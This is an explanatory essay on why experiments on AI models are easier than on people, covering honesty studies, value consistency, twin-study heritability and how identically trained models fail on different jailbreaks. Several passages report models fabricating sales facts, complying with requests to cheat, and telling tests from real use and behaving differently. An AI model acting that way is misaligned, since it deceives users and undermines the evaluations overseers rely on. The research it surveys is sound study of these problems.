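# Research constraints on human minds that AI experimentation escapes

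## Why experiments on people are hard and experiments on AI models are easier

Psychologists, neuroscientists and behavioral geneticists study why people act as they do, but they cannot duplicate a person, rerun a decision with one detail changed, or raise the same child twice. Research ethics also bars them from seriously harming people. More skill or money would do little to remove these limits. Few of them apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model is a file of numbers plus a program that runs it, and anyone who has the file can copy, alter and restore it. This makes many experiments easier, though it is less clear how much it helps researchers learn what a model values.

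The difference shows when researchers test whether a subject would still be honest if lying paid. Economists have tested this in people many times with a die. The participant rolls in private, reports the number and is paid in proportion to it, so someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 earns more and nobody can prove the lie. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, pooled 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical version with a top payment of $1, they earned 62 cents. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made no difference.

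That answers the question for a group but not for any one participant, because a reported 6 may be a lie or a lucky roll. Repetition helps a little. Someone who reports the winning side of a coin in every round is almost certainly lying, but fewer than 1 in 20 people did so. Recording the true outcome would expose individual liars, but it also changes how much people lie. When Abeler and colleagues moved the random draw onto a computer so that they could recover it later, people exaggerated significantly less than they did in private. Motives are even harder to identify. Of the many explanations they formalized, only two survived their tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest, so a single truthful report could come from either wish.

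In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and two universities, put a similar question to language models. They described a manager who praises an employee for a teammate's analysis. Owning up costs the employee a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers gave the model an honest and a deceptive option and measured the probability it assigned to each. The honest option was the likelier one about 80% of the time, and its probability tended to fall as the raise at stake grew. They also reworded the scenario, generated five separate lines of reasoning from the same starting point, and added random noise to the model's internal state as it answered. Nobody could run this combination of tests on a person in a die-rolling experiment. Deceptive answers flipped to honest ones far more readily than the reverse.

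When lying paid, though, the model itself received nothing. The raise went to a character in a story, and the model recommended a course of action without having to take it. Models were much less honest in other set-ups. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which put models under pressure to lie, none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models playing merchants under pressure to win sales fabricated product facts in 43% to 93% of cases, despite instructions to be honest. Polite requests and ethical appeals barely helped. The only wording that substantially reduced the lying was a warning about the penalty to the merchant's reputation, and it worked on only some of the models. The studies used different models and tasks, so their figures do not contradict one another, but none of them measures the honesty of language models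 in general.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, came closer to a direct comparison by giving both people and AI models a die-roll task. They classed 95% of people as honest when people reported their own rolls. They then had participants write instructions for a human or machine agent that would report for them. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents often refused, even though complying earned them money. Newer models have long since replaced these four. The experiment also tests obedience as much as honesty, since a model that reports a false 6 on request may just be following its user's instructions.

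### What an experimenter would want to do

An experimenter who wants to know why a particular subject told the truth would like to copy the subject and treat the copies differently. This is possible with an AI model, which can be copied by transferring a file, but not with a person. Even identical twins, the nearest thing to copies, are two people with different histories.

Experiments on models are also easier to repeat. A person who faces the same choice again remembers the first time, but researchers can restart a model from exactly the same text as often as they like, with no trace of the earlier attempts.

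Researchers can only partly read and change people's inner states, because brain scanners give a coarse picture and electrodes reach few cells. Researchers who have an AI model's weights can record every number the model computes and overwrite any of them.

Researchers can't experiment on people's upbringing, since no one may assign children to be raised by liars. AI developers can retrain a model on different material, but this is expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Experiments that vary a model's training therefore mostly use small models or repeat only the last and cheapest stages.

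Finally, the experimenter may want to deceive the subject, for instance by making them believe they can lie unobserved. Ethics committees limit such deception of people, and many economists avoid it entirely. With a model, a researcher can invent the whole situation. The deception does not always work, because some models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, as the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) noted.

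### How a language model is made and run

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights in two broad stages.

In pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including text written by a liar. Developers then shape how the model behaves in post-training. They may train it further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm shifts the weights toward outputs that score well with human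 raters or on an automatic check.

A training run is one complete execution of training, from starting weights to finished model. The starting weights are random, and usually the order of the data is too. A number called the random seed determines both. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models, a little like siblings from one household. During a run, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. A researcher can later load a checkpoint and question the model as it was at that point.

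After training, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The model works from its context, which is all the text it has been given or has written so far, including the developer's instructions and the conversation with the user. The program turns that text into numbers and passes them through the layers, each of which computes temporary numbers called activations. The final output is a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The program draws one fragment at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the context and repeats the process.

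A single sampled answer reveals little about whether a model is honest. Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of correcting the manager and a 0.2 probability of accepting the praise. About one answer in five will then be dishonest, even though neither the model nor the situation has changed. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so two samples can diverge early and end in opposite choices.

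How much of this a researcher can do depends on whether they have access to the model's weights. Some developers publish the weights, and these models are called "open-weight". Others, such as Anthropic with its Claude models, keep the weights private and let outsiders use the model only through an interface. Outsiders can still write contexts and collect samples, but they cannot read activations, edit weights or load earlier checkpoints.

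### What counts as a value

The working definition of a value is a lasting tendency to favor some outcomes over others that guides choices across many situations. It is adapted from psychology. In the notes to its questionnaire on human values, the European Social Survey (2023) describes values as beliefs that are closely linked to feeling, refer to desirable goals and transcend specific situations. Honesty, one of its examples, may matter at work, in sport, in politics and among strangers. The working definition keeps the goals and the reach across situations but drops belief and feeling, because there is no agreed way to establish either in a language model.

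By this definition, a single honest act is weak evidence that a person values honesty. Someone who tells the truth only when they might be checked has a tendency to protect their reputation, which is a different value from honesty even if both would lead them to say the same things for years.

Researchers dispute whether language models have preferences of their own. Some see a model as a text generator that can play any number of characters but has no preferences itself. Others think stable preferences emerge as models grow larger. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested the second view with a modest requirement that a model that prefers A to B should still prefer A after A gets better. The researchers wrote each of 100 statements in seven grades, from least to most attractive, and compared every grade with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model's preferences are consistent,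 the rate at which it picks a statement over a given alternative should never drop from one grade to the next. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, only 41.3% of these seven-grade sequences passed. With reasoning the figure rose to 58.6%, and a smaller version of the same model reached 74.3%. The test is severe, because one small dip fails a sequence that otherwise rises. Even so, these are poor scores for a system that supposedly has a settled ranking of outcomes.

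Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They define a model's values as the latent and stable preference structure reflected in its subjective judgments across diverse contexts, and they put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Answers varied between runs but clustered around a center. For most models, that center was farther from the closest-matching country in the World Values Survey than any two countries were from each other. Some of the evidence that answers vary comes from an emoji prediction task, which is a weak proxy for moral judgment.

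For Zhang and colleagues, stability means that a model's answers average out to the same result, while for Ajayi and colleagues it means that separate choices are consistent with one another. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, and the working definition doesn't specify which one a value has to pass.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison with brain research goes back at least to a short note by Chris Olah, whom Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits as one of the first to attempt a systematic program for understanding the insides of neural networks. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah gave six reasons why his job was easier than a neuroscientist's:

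1. He could record the response of every neuron to as many inputs as he liked, with no noise or fatigue, and return later to find the same neurons unchanged.
2. He had the full wiring diagram and also the strength of each connection, which neuroscientists would lack even if they finished mapping the brain's wiring.
3. Many artificial neurons share the same weights, so there are far fewer distinct ones to study. He put the human primary visual cortex at about 150 million neurons and the early vision layers of one image network at about 1,000.
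4. He could build an input from scratch to excite a chosen neuron, which helps to show whether it responds to a whole dog's head or only to an ear.
5. He could silence neurons, force them to fire or edit single connections.
6. Researchers everywhere could study the identical network and build on one another's findings, whereas every brain is different and eventually becomes unavailable.

Olah added "Reduced Moral Murkiness" as a bonus, because no animals suffer and no ethics board has to approve the work, although he thought it worth asking whether networks might someday deserve moral consideration. He was writing mostly about networks that process images, and the third advantage applies mainly to them. All six concern how a network works inside, and he made no claim about values.

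In *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse*, a September 2023 essay on the concentration of power, Quintin Pope worried that AIs would prove much easier to control than people, partly because they make better research subjects. An experimenter can restore an AI to its exact original state after each trial, so one experiment cannot contaminate the next. AIs cost less than human participants, and a technique that works on one copy works on all of them, which justifies spending more to find it. They have no legal protections and cannot sue. Pope also noted that the public thinks better of people who study how to control AIs than of people who study how to control humans. He concluded that research on controlling AIs would advance much faster than research on controlling people.

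That conclusion combines two claims. The first is that experiments on AIs are easier, which anyone with a model's weights can check by restoring the model and running it again. The second is a prediction that easier experiments will show how to shape what AIs do. It depends on the results holding in situations nobody has tried, which critics doubt, as in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*. Even if Pope was right about shaping behavior, developers could take longer to learn what a model values. They might train a model to correct the manager every time without learning whether it values honesty, approval or whatever earned a high score in training.

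If the second claim does extend to values, each operation should help with a different part of the honesty question:

| Limit on research with people | Counterpart with an AI model | What it might reveal about values |
|---|---|---|
| No one can copy a person | Copy the weights | Whether a change in the situation alone turns an honest subject dishonest |
| No one can replay a decision | Restore the context and sample again | How strongly the model favors honesty, and which detail tips the choice |
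| Researchers can read and alter only a little of a living brain | Record, remove or overwrite activations | Which internal processes produce the honest choice |
| No one can raise the same child twice | Repeat training with other data or another seed | Which parts of training the tendency depends on |
| No one can return to a subject's childhood | Load an earlier checkpoint | When the tendency first appeared |
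| Ethics rules restrict deception and harm | Stage false threats, bribes and chances to lie unseen | Whether honesty holds when lying looks safe and profitable |
| Participants are costly and tire | Run very large numbers of trials | Whether the tendency reaches across many situations |

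## Identical copies compared with twin and adoption studies

Nobody can copy a child and raise the copies differently, so behavioral geneticists study identical twins, who grow from a single fertilized egg, and adopted children, who get their genes from one family and their upbringing from another. They use both groups to estimate how much of the variation between people is associated with genes and how much with environment. These estimates describe a population and don't explain how any one person turned out. Copying an AI model, by contrast, makes it easy to study that particular model, but gives little information about why training produced it and not a slightly different one.

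### How twins give an estimate of heritability

Identical twins start life with the same genes. Fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both types usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, genes are the obvious explanation.

To put a number on this, researchers divide the variation in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genetic differences. C is the share that goes with the environment twins have in common, such as their parents' income. E covers whatever makes twins in the same home differ, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, and fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. The correlations between twins should therefore be:

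rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

MZ stands for monozygotic, or identical, and DZ for dizygotic, or fraternal. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, and the rest follows:

A (heritability) = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C (shared environment) = 2rDZ − rMZ

E (non-shared environment and error) = 1 − rMZ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that scores on an honesty test correlate at 0.60 in identical twins and 0.35 in fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50, the shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.35) − 0.60 = 0.10, and the remaining 0.40 is non-shared environment and error.

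A heritability of 0.50 for honesty means that genetic differences account for half of the variation in honesty within one population, not that half of a person's honesty comes from their genes. It can change when the population does, even if nobody's genes or upbringing change. *Worldwide Well-Being* (Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues, 2023) showed this with simulated twins. The simulation started from earlier findings within countries, a heritability of 0.38 for well-being and no effect of shared environment. It then generated twin pairs for 157 countries, using each country's real average and spread, and pooled them. Both twins in a Finnish pair are likely to be happier than both twins in an Afghan pair, so pooling made twins look more alike. The correlations rose from 0.38 to 0.50 for identical twins and from 0.19 to 0.34 for fraternal twins. By the equations above, heritability falls to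 0.32 and the effect of shared environment rises from zero to 0.18.

### Assumptions behind twin and adoption studies

The twin equations assume that the environment makes identical twins no more alike than it makes fraternal twins, which is called the equal environments assumption. *How to estimate heritability* (Barry, Walker and colleagues, 2022) explains that if this assumption is false, some of the environment's effect gets counted as genetic and the heritability estimate is too high.

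In the invented example, suppose teachers and relatives treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation. With equal treatment, that correlation would have been 0.55 instead of 0.60, and the heritability estimate would have been 2 × (0.55 − 0.35) = 0.40 instead of 0.50. The error grows from 0.05 to 0.10 because the formula doubles the difference between the two correlations.

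Identical twins can be treated more alike than fraternal twins without violating the equal environments assumption. According to *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, if identical twins get similar treatment because their genes lead them to behave alike, the extra resemblance still counts as genetic.

Researchers can test the equal environments assumption by studying twins whose parents are wrong about which type they are. In *Parental Reports of Infant and Child Eating Behaviors are not Affected*, parents mistook 220 of 749 identical twins for fraternal when the children were eight months old. If the label shaped how alike twins became, identical twins with the wrong label should resemble each other less. Earlier studies of this type mostly supported the assumption, but they test only the effects of what people believe about the twins. Fosse, Joseph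 and Richardson (2015), in *A Critical Assessment of the Equal-Environment Assumption of the Twin Method*, objected that nobody had directly tested the assumption for schizophrenia against childhood adversity, such as bullying and abuse. If identical twins have more similar experiences of adversity than fraternal twins, they argued, the assumption probably fails for that disorder.

The equations also treat genes and environment as separate amounts that add together, but the two often interact, meaning that a gene's effect depends on the environment. A genetic variant might make children more honest, for example, but only in strict homes. Identical twins always share both the variant and the home, so the interaction makes them more alike than fraternal twins, and the equations count it as genetic. If the variant instead matters only for children who meet a particular teacher, and just one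 twin meets her, the equations count the interaction as non-shared environment. Researchers can't tell from the correlations alone that either has happened.

Adoption studies separate genes from upbringing more directly. Genes are a likely reason if adopted children resemble birth parents who did not raise them, and the home is a likely reason if they resemble their adoptive parents. This works only if agencies place children without regard to their background. If an agency tends to place the children of educated parents with educated adopters, a practice called selective placement, the children may resemble their birth parents partly because the two homes are similar, and their adoptive parents partly because the two families are genetically similar. Researchers can correct for this matching only on traits that somebody recorded.

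Twin and adoption studies partly check each other because selective placement does not affect twin studies and unequal treatment of twins does not affect adoption studies. *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities* describes their limitations as generally complementary and treats agreement between them as strong evidence.

### What these methods have found about values

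*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. It sorted the values into two pairs of opposites: concern for others against self-interest, and openness to change against attachment to tradition and security. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. That range excludes the non-significant estimates, so it probably makes values look more heritable than the full set of results would.

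The shared environment generally had weaker effects than genes, which counts against the common belief that parents pass on their values to their children through how they raise them. The non-shared environment contributed to every value.

Studies that estimate heritability from people's DNA avoid the equal environments assumption, but for years their estimates were much lower than those from twin studies. Geneticists called the gap "missing heritability". Some thought it came from rare genetic variants that the DNA studies had not measured, and others thought the twin estimates were too high.

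In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026; online November 2025) looked for the missing heritability in the whole genomes of 347,630 people in Britain, all of European ancestry and none closely related. Some pairs of strangers share slightly more DNA than others by chance, and the researchers measured how much more alike those pairs were in 34 traits and diseases. Heritability averaged 28%, ranging from 7.5% for number of children to 71% for height. They also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. The DNA of unrelated people accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives.

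Both sides of the debate claimed victory, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*. Those who believe that most traits are highly heritable pointed to the 88% as evidence that researchers had found nearly all of the missing genes. Their opponents pointed to the 28%. In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev noted that two other methods, both based on genetic differences within families, also gave averages of about 30%. Twin studies of similar traits typically give 50% to 60%, so he concluded that they overestimate heritability about twofold.

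Astral Codex Ten thought neither side had won. The study's short intelligence test was unreliable, and correcting for that would raise the heritability of intelligence from 33% to about 55%, within the range twin studies suggest. But blood measurements were also less heritable than in twin studies, and a poor intelligence test can't explain that. The other side often points to people choosing partners who resemble them, but that can't explain it either, because people don't choose partners based on white blood cell count.

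The study settles even less about values, because none of the 34 traits was a value. The closest was probably neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, with an estimate of 18.5%. The results for education and intelligence also suggest that values would be hard to study this way. According to Gusev, the estimates for those two traits fell from 48% to 61% down to 32% to 34% as Wainschtein and colleagues corrected for ancestry and for where in Britain people were born. The same corrections barely changed the estimate for height. Values also differ between regions and families, so estimates for them may need similar corrections, and nobody knows how much correction is enough.

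### Identical fish in identical tanks

If genes and known environments caused all the differences between individuals, clones raised in the same conditions should behave alike. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) tested this with the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. The researchers moved some fish into separate compartments on the day of birth, with the same food, light and temperature. At seven weeks, they put each fish in an open tank four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

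The fish differed in behavior, and these differences lasted from one test to the next and made up about 30% of all the variation. Other fish, which had spent their first 7 or 28 days in groups of four, differed from one another as much as the isolated ones did. In May 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (2026) because they had assigned the body sizes to the wrong fish. They repeated the analysis with the right sizes and reached the same main conclusions.

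The experiment can't show where the differences came from. Water passed between the compartments, so some fish may have smelled things that others did not, and a small early difference could have grown as each fish reacted to it. Chance events during growth may also have been enough to cause the differences. *Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2022) describes a later series of experiments on the same species, in which fish already differed in swimming speed on their first day, and those differences predicted their speed ten weeks later.

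Plomin suspects that much of what twin studies call the non-shared environment is biological noise of this kind. Researchers have spent thirty years looking for experiences that make children in one family different from each other, with little success. In one study of 4,000 pairs of twins, parents' ratings of many features of the children's environments explained only 0.2% of the non-shared variation in behavior problems at age 21. If Plomin is right, even a psychologist who could clone people and control their upbringing could not predict how each clone would turn out.

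### Three ways for AI models to be related

Two AI models can be related in at least three ways, and only one of them is copying in the strict sense.

The simplest kind of copy is an exact duplicate of a model's weights. Given the same context, both copies assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. A researcher can tell one copy that an auditor will check its report and leave that sentence out for the other. If one copy is then more likely to answer honestly, the sentence caused the difference, because everything else was the same.

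Two models can also share a base model (the product of pretraining) but be post-trained separately, for instance on the same examples in a different order.

Finally, a developer can train a second model from scratch, using the same data and settings but new random starting weights. The two models then share no weights.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used refusals to measure how much each relationship matters. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some wordings get past that training, and evaluators usually look for these wordings by testing a single model. The researchers asked whether a second model trained with the same recipe would fail on the same prompts.

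The researchers used 25 sets of pretraining data. For each set, they took three base models pretrained with different random seeds and gave each one the same safety training twice, also with different seeds. This produced 150 small models, each with about 1 billion weights. Every model answered 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and the researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt. For each pair of models, they calculated a correlation across the prompts, corrected for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. A high correlation means the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. They called models with the same base model "MZ twins", after monozygotic (identical) human twins.

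| What the two models share | Correlation in Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The same base model ("MZ twins") | 0.984 |
| The same data and the same seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor seed | 0.779 |

Repeating post-training on the same base model hardly changed which prompts it failed on. Repeating pretraining on the same data changed this a great deal, and changing the data as well made only a little more difference. The three effects ranked in the same order for all 25 datasets. From one model's pattern of failures, the researchers could pick out its twin among 75 candidates every time, but they correctly identified the training data for only 24 of 50 models.

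These numbers are not comparable with the correlations in twin studies. A twin study measures one trait in many pairs of people, while Chang and colleagues compared two models at a time across thousands of prompts. Some prompts are hard for almost any model and others are easy, so even unrelated models will correlate fairly highly, and 0.779 does not mean that models trained on different data are nearly the same. On a subset of the prompts, the researchers could correct for the general difficulty of each prompt's parts. The gap between "MZ twins" and models that shared only their data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

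The comparison is simpler than a twin study in one respect, because the researchers decided what each pair of models would share. They could find the effect of sharing a base model by subtraction, without anything like the assumption that fraternal twins share half their genes. They also gave every base model the same safety training, so they did not have to assume equal environments.

### Why the same seed does not give the same model

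The 0.844 comes from an experiment that closely resembles the one with the fish. Chang and colleagues took one of the base models and pretrained it twice more from its original seed. The new runs began with exactly the same starting weights and saw the same data in the same order. The results should have been identical if the seed fixed everything that matters. Instead, the new models were only slightly more like the original than models from other seeds were. (For this set of data, models with different seeds correlated at 0.814.)

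The remaining difference came from the computers. Graphics chips do not always carry out a long calculation in the same order, and each order rounds the numbers a little differently. These small differences can grow over a long training run. The researchers' own two runs correlated with each other at only 0.851, so their use of different hardware and software from the original developers doesn't explain the result.

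Sharing only the starting weights, or only the order of the data, did not make models detectably more alike. So the best explanation for the close match between "MZ twins" is that both contain the product of the same pretraining run. Reproducing that product requires copying the weights, because repeating the instructions is not enough.

Bierbach's team could not rule out that each fish had lived in a slightly different tank. The researchers who trained the models controlled the starting point and every piece of training data, and the models still differed from one another. This shows that a complicated learning process can turn very small disturbances into lasting differences in behavior, though it doesn't show that the fish differed for the same reason.

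### How often a model fails is a different question

The data had a larger influence on how often models failed overall. When Chang and colleagues compared the models' average failure rates, the data accounted for 49% of the variance, the base model for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the plausible range for the data's share is 12% to 70%.

The two results are compatible. Training data can make a model more or less likely to refuse in general, while chance differences in pretraining affect which particular prompts it fails to refuse. Similarly, two students of the same teacher may get about the same number of exam questions wrong but miss different ones.

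The average is probably the more relevant measure for studying values, since a value is supposed to guide choices across many situations. A model that fails on one odd wording but not on another may just have a gap in its training. But the average also depended partly on the particular training run, so testing one model is an imperfect way to learn what its training recipe produces.

There are other reasons for caution. Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, and a model can do so without any wider concern about harm. All 150 models came from one family and went through similar post-training. The software that classified the answers also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Two of the researchers classified 1,200 answers from four models themselves to check that these errors had not created the main result, and "MZ twins"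 still matched each other better than models from different runs did.

### Other evidence on differences between training runs

Earlier studies had found that models can differ in detail while performing about equally well. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs on the same dataset, ten for each of five model sizes. Models of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but agreed only moderately on individual answers (about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the largest models had unusual accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in error during training. Measures of gender bias also varied widely, though van der Wal and colleagues attributed this mostly to unreliable tests. Tests of values have the same problem. If two runs get different scores, researchers can't tell whether the models differ or the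 test is noisy until they measure the noise.

Even post-training can vary more than the 0.984 suggests. Three models in *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, learned from identical data but failed an identity test 3, 9 and 18 times out of 50. Anyone judging the recipe from a single model would have reached a very different opinion depending on which one they saw.

All of these models are tiny compared with those in everyday use, and larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the word predictions of models from five of the *PolyPythias* seeds. The models grew apart early in training, and then the larger ones slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. The gap Chang and colleagues found between "MZ twins" and models from different runs was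 somewhat smaller at 1 billion weights than at 150 or 300 million, but it was still large. Nobody has repeated their experiment at the size of a leading commercial model. Other researchers have pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting weights, and each took about 15,000 hours of computing on a specialized chip.

### Swapping upbringings between models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes something closer to an adoption study. The researchers tested whether a model's cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgment, come from pretraining or from post-training on instructions. In a test for one such bias, anchoring, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, sometimes after first asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. A model with the bias chooses a higher figure after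 seeing the 74%.

One study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original developers had trained them on different sets of instructions. The researchers trained each base model on both sets, three times per set with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. In an adoption study, the base model would be the birth family and the instructions the adoptive family. Selective placement could not arise, because each base model received both sets of instructions.

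Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instructions. On a scale from 0 (no separation between groups) to 1 (perfect separation), grouping the models by base scored 0.104 and grouping them by instructions scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably. Two biases had originally pointed in opposite directions in the two models, and most of the crossed models kept the direction of their base. The same pattern appeared in models that other people had built from two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral.

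Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Their design shows that the base model matters, but it can't show why. OLMo and T5 differ in size, architecture and data, and each comes from a single pretraining run. In the later results on refusals, the accidents of one run affected which prompts a model refused more than the data did. Some of the apparent influence of pretraining data on biases may therefore be chance. Separating the two would take several pretraining runs on the same data.

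The result may not carry over to values either. Anchoring on a number is not a preference for one outcome over another, and developers do not usually train models specifically to avoid it, whereas they do train them to be honest. To save money, the researchers also adjusted only a small set of added weights and used a reduced version of one set of instructions. Heavier training aimed directly at honesty might override more of what a model learned in pretraining.

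### What copies can answer

Copies are well suited to questions about a particular model. To learn whether a chatbot stays honest when it appears that nobody will check, a researcher can test copies in hundreds of situations that differ in one detail. The answer is useful to everyone who uses that version of the chatbot, because they are all using copies of the same model, whereas a finding about one person would rarely apply so widely.

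Copies can't show whether the training recipe reliably produces honest models. A thousand copies of one model all come from one training run, so if that run produced an honest model by luck, every copy would be honest too. To claim that a training method makes models honest, a developer needs to repeat the training, and the evidence on refusals suggests repeating pretraining as well as post-training. Developers can rarely afford this at the scale of a leading model, so such claims often rest on a single base model. A developer that pretrains a replacement, even on the same data, has to test for honesty again.

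## Replaying one decision and the missing counterfactual

Suppose a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis and mentions that the teammate has left the company. The employee accepts the praise. We might want to know whether she would have corrected him if he had not mentioned the departure. This is an individual-level counterfactual, meaning what a particular subject would have done at a particular moment if one thing had been different. Nobody can observe it in a person. Researchers can come much closer with a language model, though they usually measure a change in probabilities, which is slightly different.

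### One outcome is always missing

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. He built on a framework from Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Every unit, which can be a person, a plot of land or anything else that can receive a treatment, has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is:

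Y(1) − Y(0)

Researchers can observe a person's outcome under only one of two alternatives. Holland's example was a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. Her school can test her after the program she took, but it will never know how she would have scored after the other.

Randomized experiments get around this by estimating the average effect across a group. If a coin toss decides which employees hear about the departure, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way. The average outcome among those who heard then estimates the average Y(1) for everyone, the average among the rest estimates the average Y(0), and the difference estimates the average effect. Without the coin toss, managers might mention the departure mostly to employees they already distrust, and the comparison would mix the effect of the remark with the effect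 of the distrust.

However, an average effect can conceal opposite effects on different people. Suppose the remark raises the share of employees who accept the praise by 20 percentage points. It may have led 20 people in every 100 to take the credit, or it may have led 30 to take it and 10 others, who felt sorry for the absent teammate, to give it back. The experiment would show the same result in both cases. Holland warned that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to the one person a researcher cares about.

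### Testing the same person twice

In a crossover trial, each participant gets both treatments, in random order, and serves as their own comparison. This removes differences between people from the comparison, so in theory it needs only half as many participants as an ordinary trial for the same precision, according to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*. Doctors can run a crossover trial on a single patient by switching between the treatments several times.

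The two outcomes still come from different moments, so the researcher has to assume that order and timing make no difference. Holland split this into two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response to a treatment does not depend on when the treatment happens. Causal transience means that the first treatment leaves no change that affects the second measurement. Both assumptions are reasonable for a light switch if the light has not been flickering on its own.

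They are less reasonable for patients. If a drug is still working when the placebo period starts, the placebo will look effective. Researchers therefore often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, or ignore the first measurements after each switch. But *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that ignoring early measurements requires untestable assumptions about how long the first treatment's effect lasts, and that this duration is hard to estimate from one patient who switches only a few times.

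These problems are worse in a test of honesty. An employee who remembers the first conversation may guess what the researchers are looking for, want to seem consistent, or have a better excuse ready. A drug leaves the body in days or weeks, but no washout period would make the situation new to her again.

### What restoring the context changes

If a language model's only memory is its context, restoring that context returns the model to its state before the decision. Both of Holland's assumptions then hold because of how the program works, so the researcher does not have to argue for them.

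Because the program samples its output at random, the researcher still has to run both versions many times. In an invented example, a researcher generates 100 continuations of the manager's conversation with the remark about the departure included, and 100 of an otherwise identical conversation without it. The model accepts the praise in 62 of the first set and 20 of the second.

Difference = 0.62 − 0.20 = 0.42

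Standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.06

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if the researcher repeated the experiment. Here, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.54, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With 1,000 continuations of each kind, the standard error would drop to about 0.02.

No experiment on people gives an equivalent result. The 0.42 is an average over random draws from one model at one point in one conversation, not an average over subjects.

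### Holding the random draws fixed

The result still doesn't settle what caused any single output. If the true probabilities are exactly 0.62 and 0.20, at least 42 of the 62 dishonest continuations would have been honest without the remark, because only 20 in 100 would have been dishonest without it. But the number could be as high as 62, if the remark made the model honest in those 20 cases.

To narrow this down, a researcher has to rerun the decision with the same luck. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to do this. A model assigns a score to every possible next fragment of text. To draw a fragment at random, the program can add a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and choose the fragment with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. All the chance is in the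 added numbers, so a researcher can keep them, change something else and see what the model would have written. If nobody kept the numbers, the paper's algorithm works backward from the text and draws a set that could have produced it.

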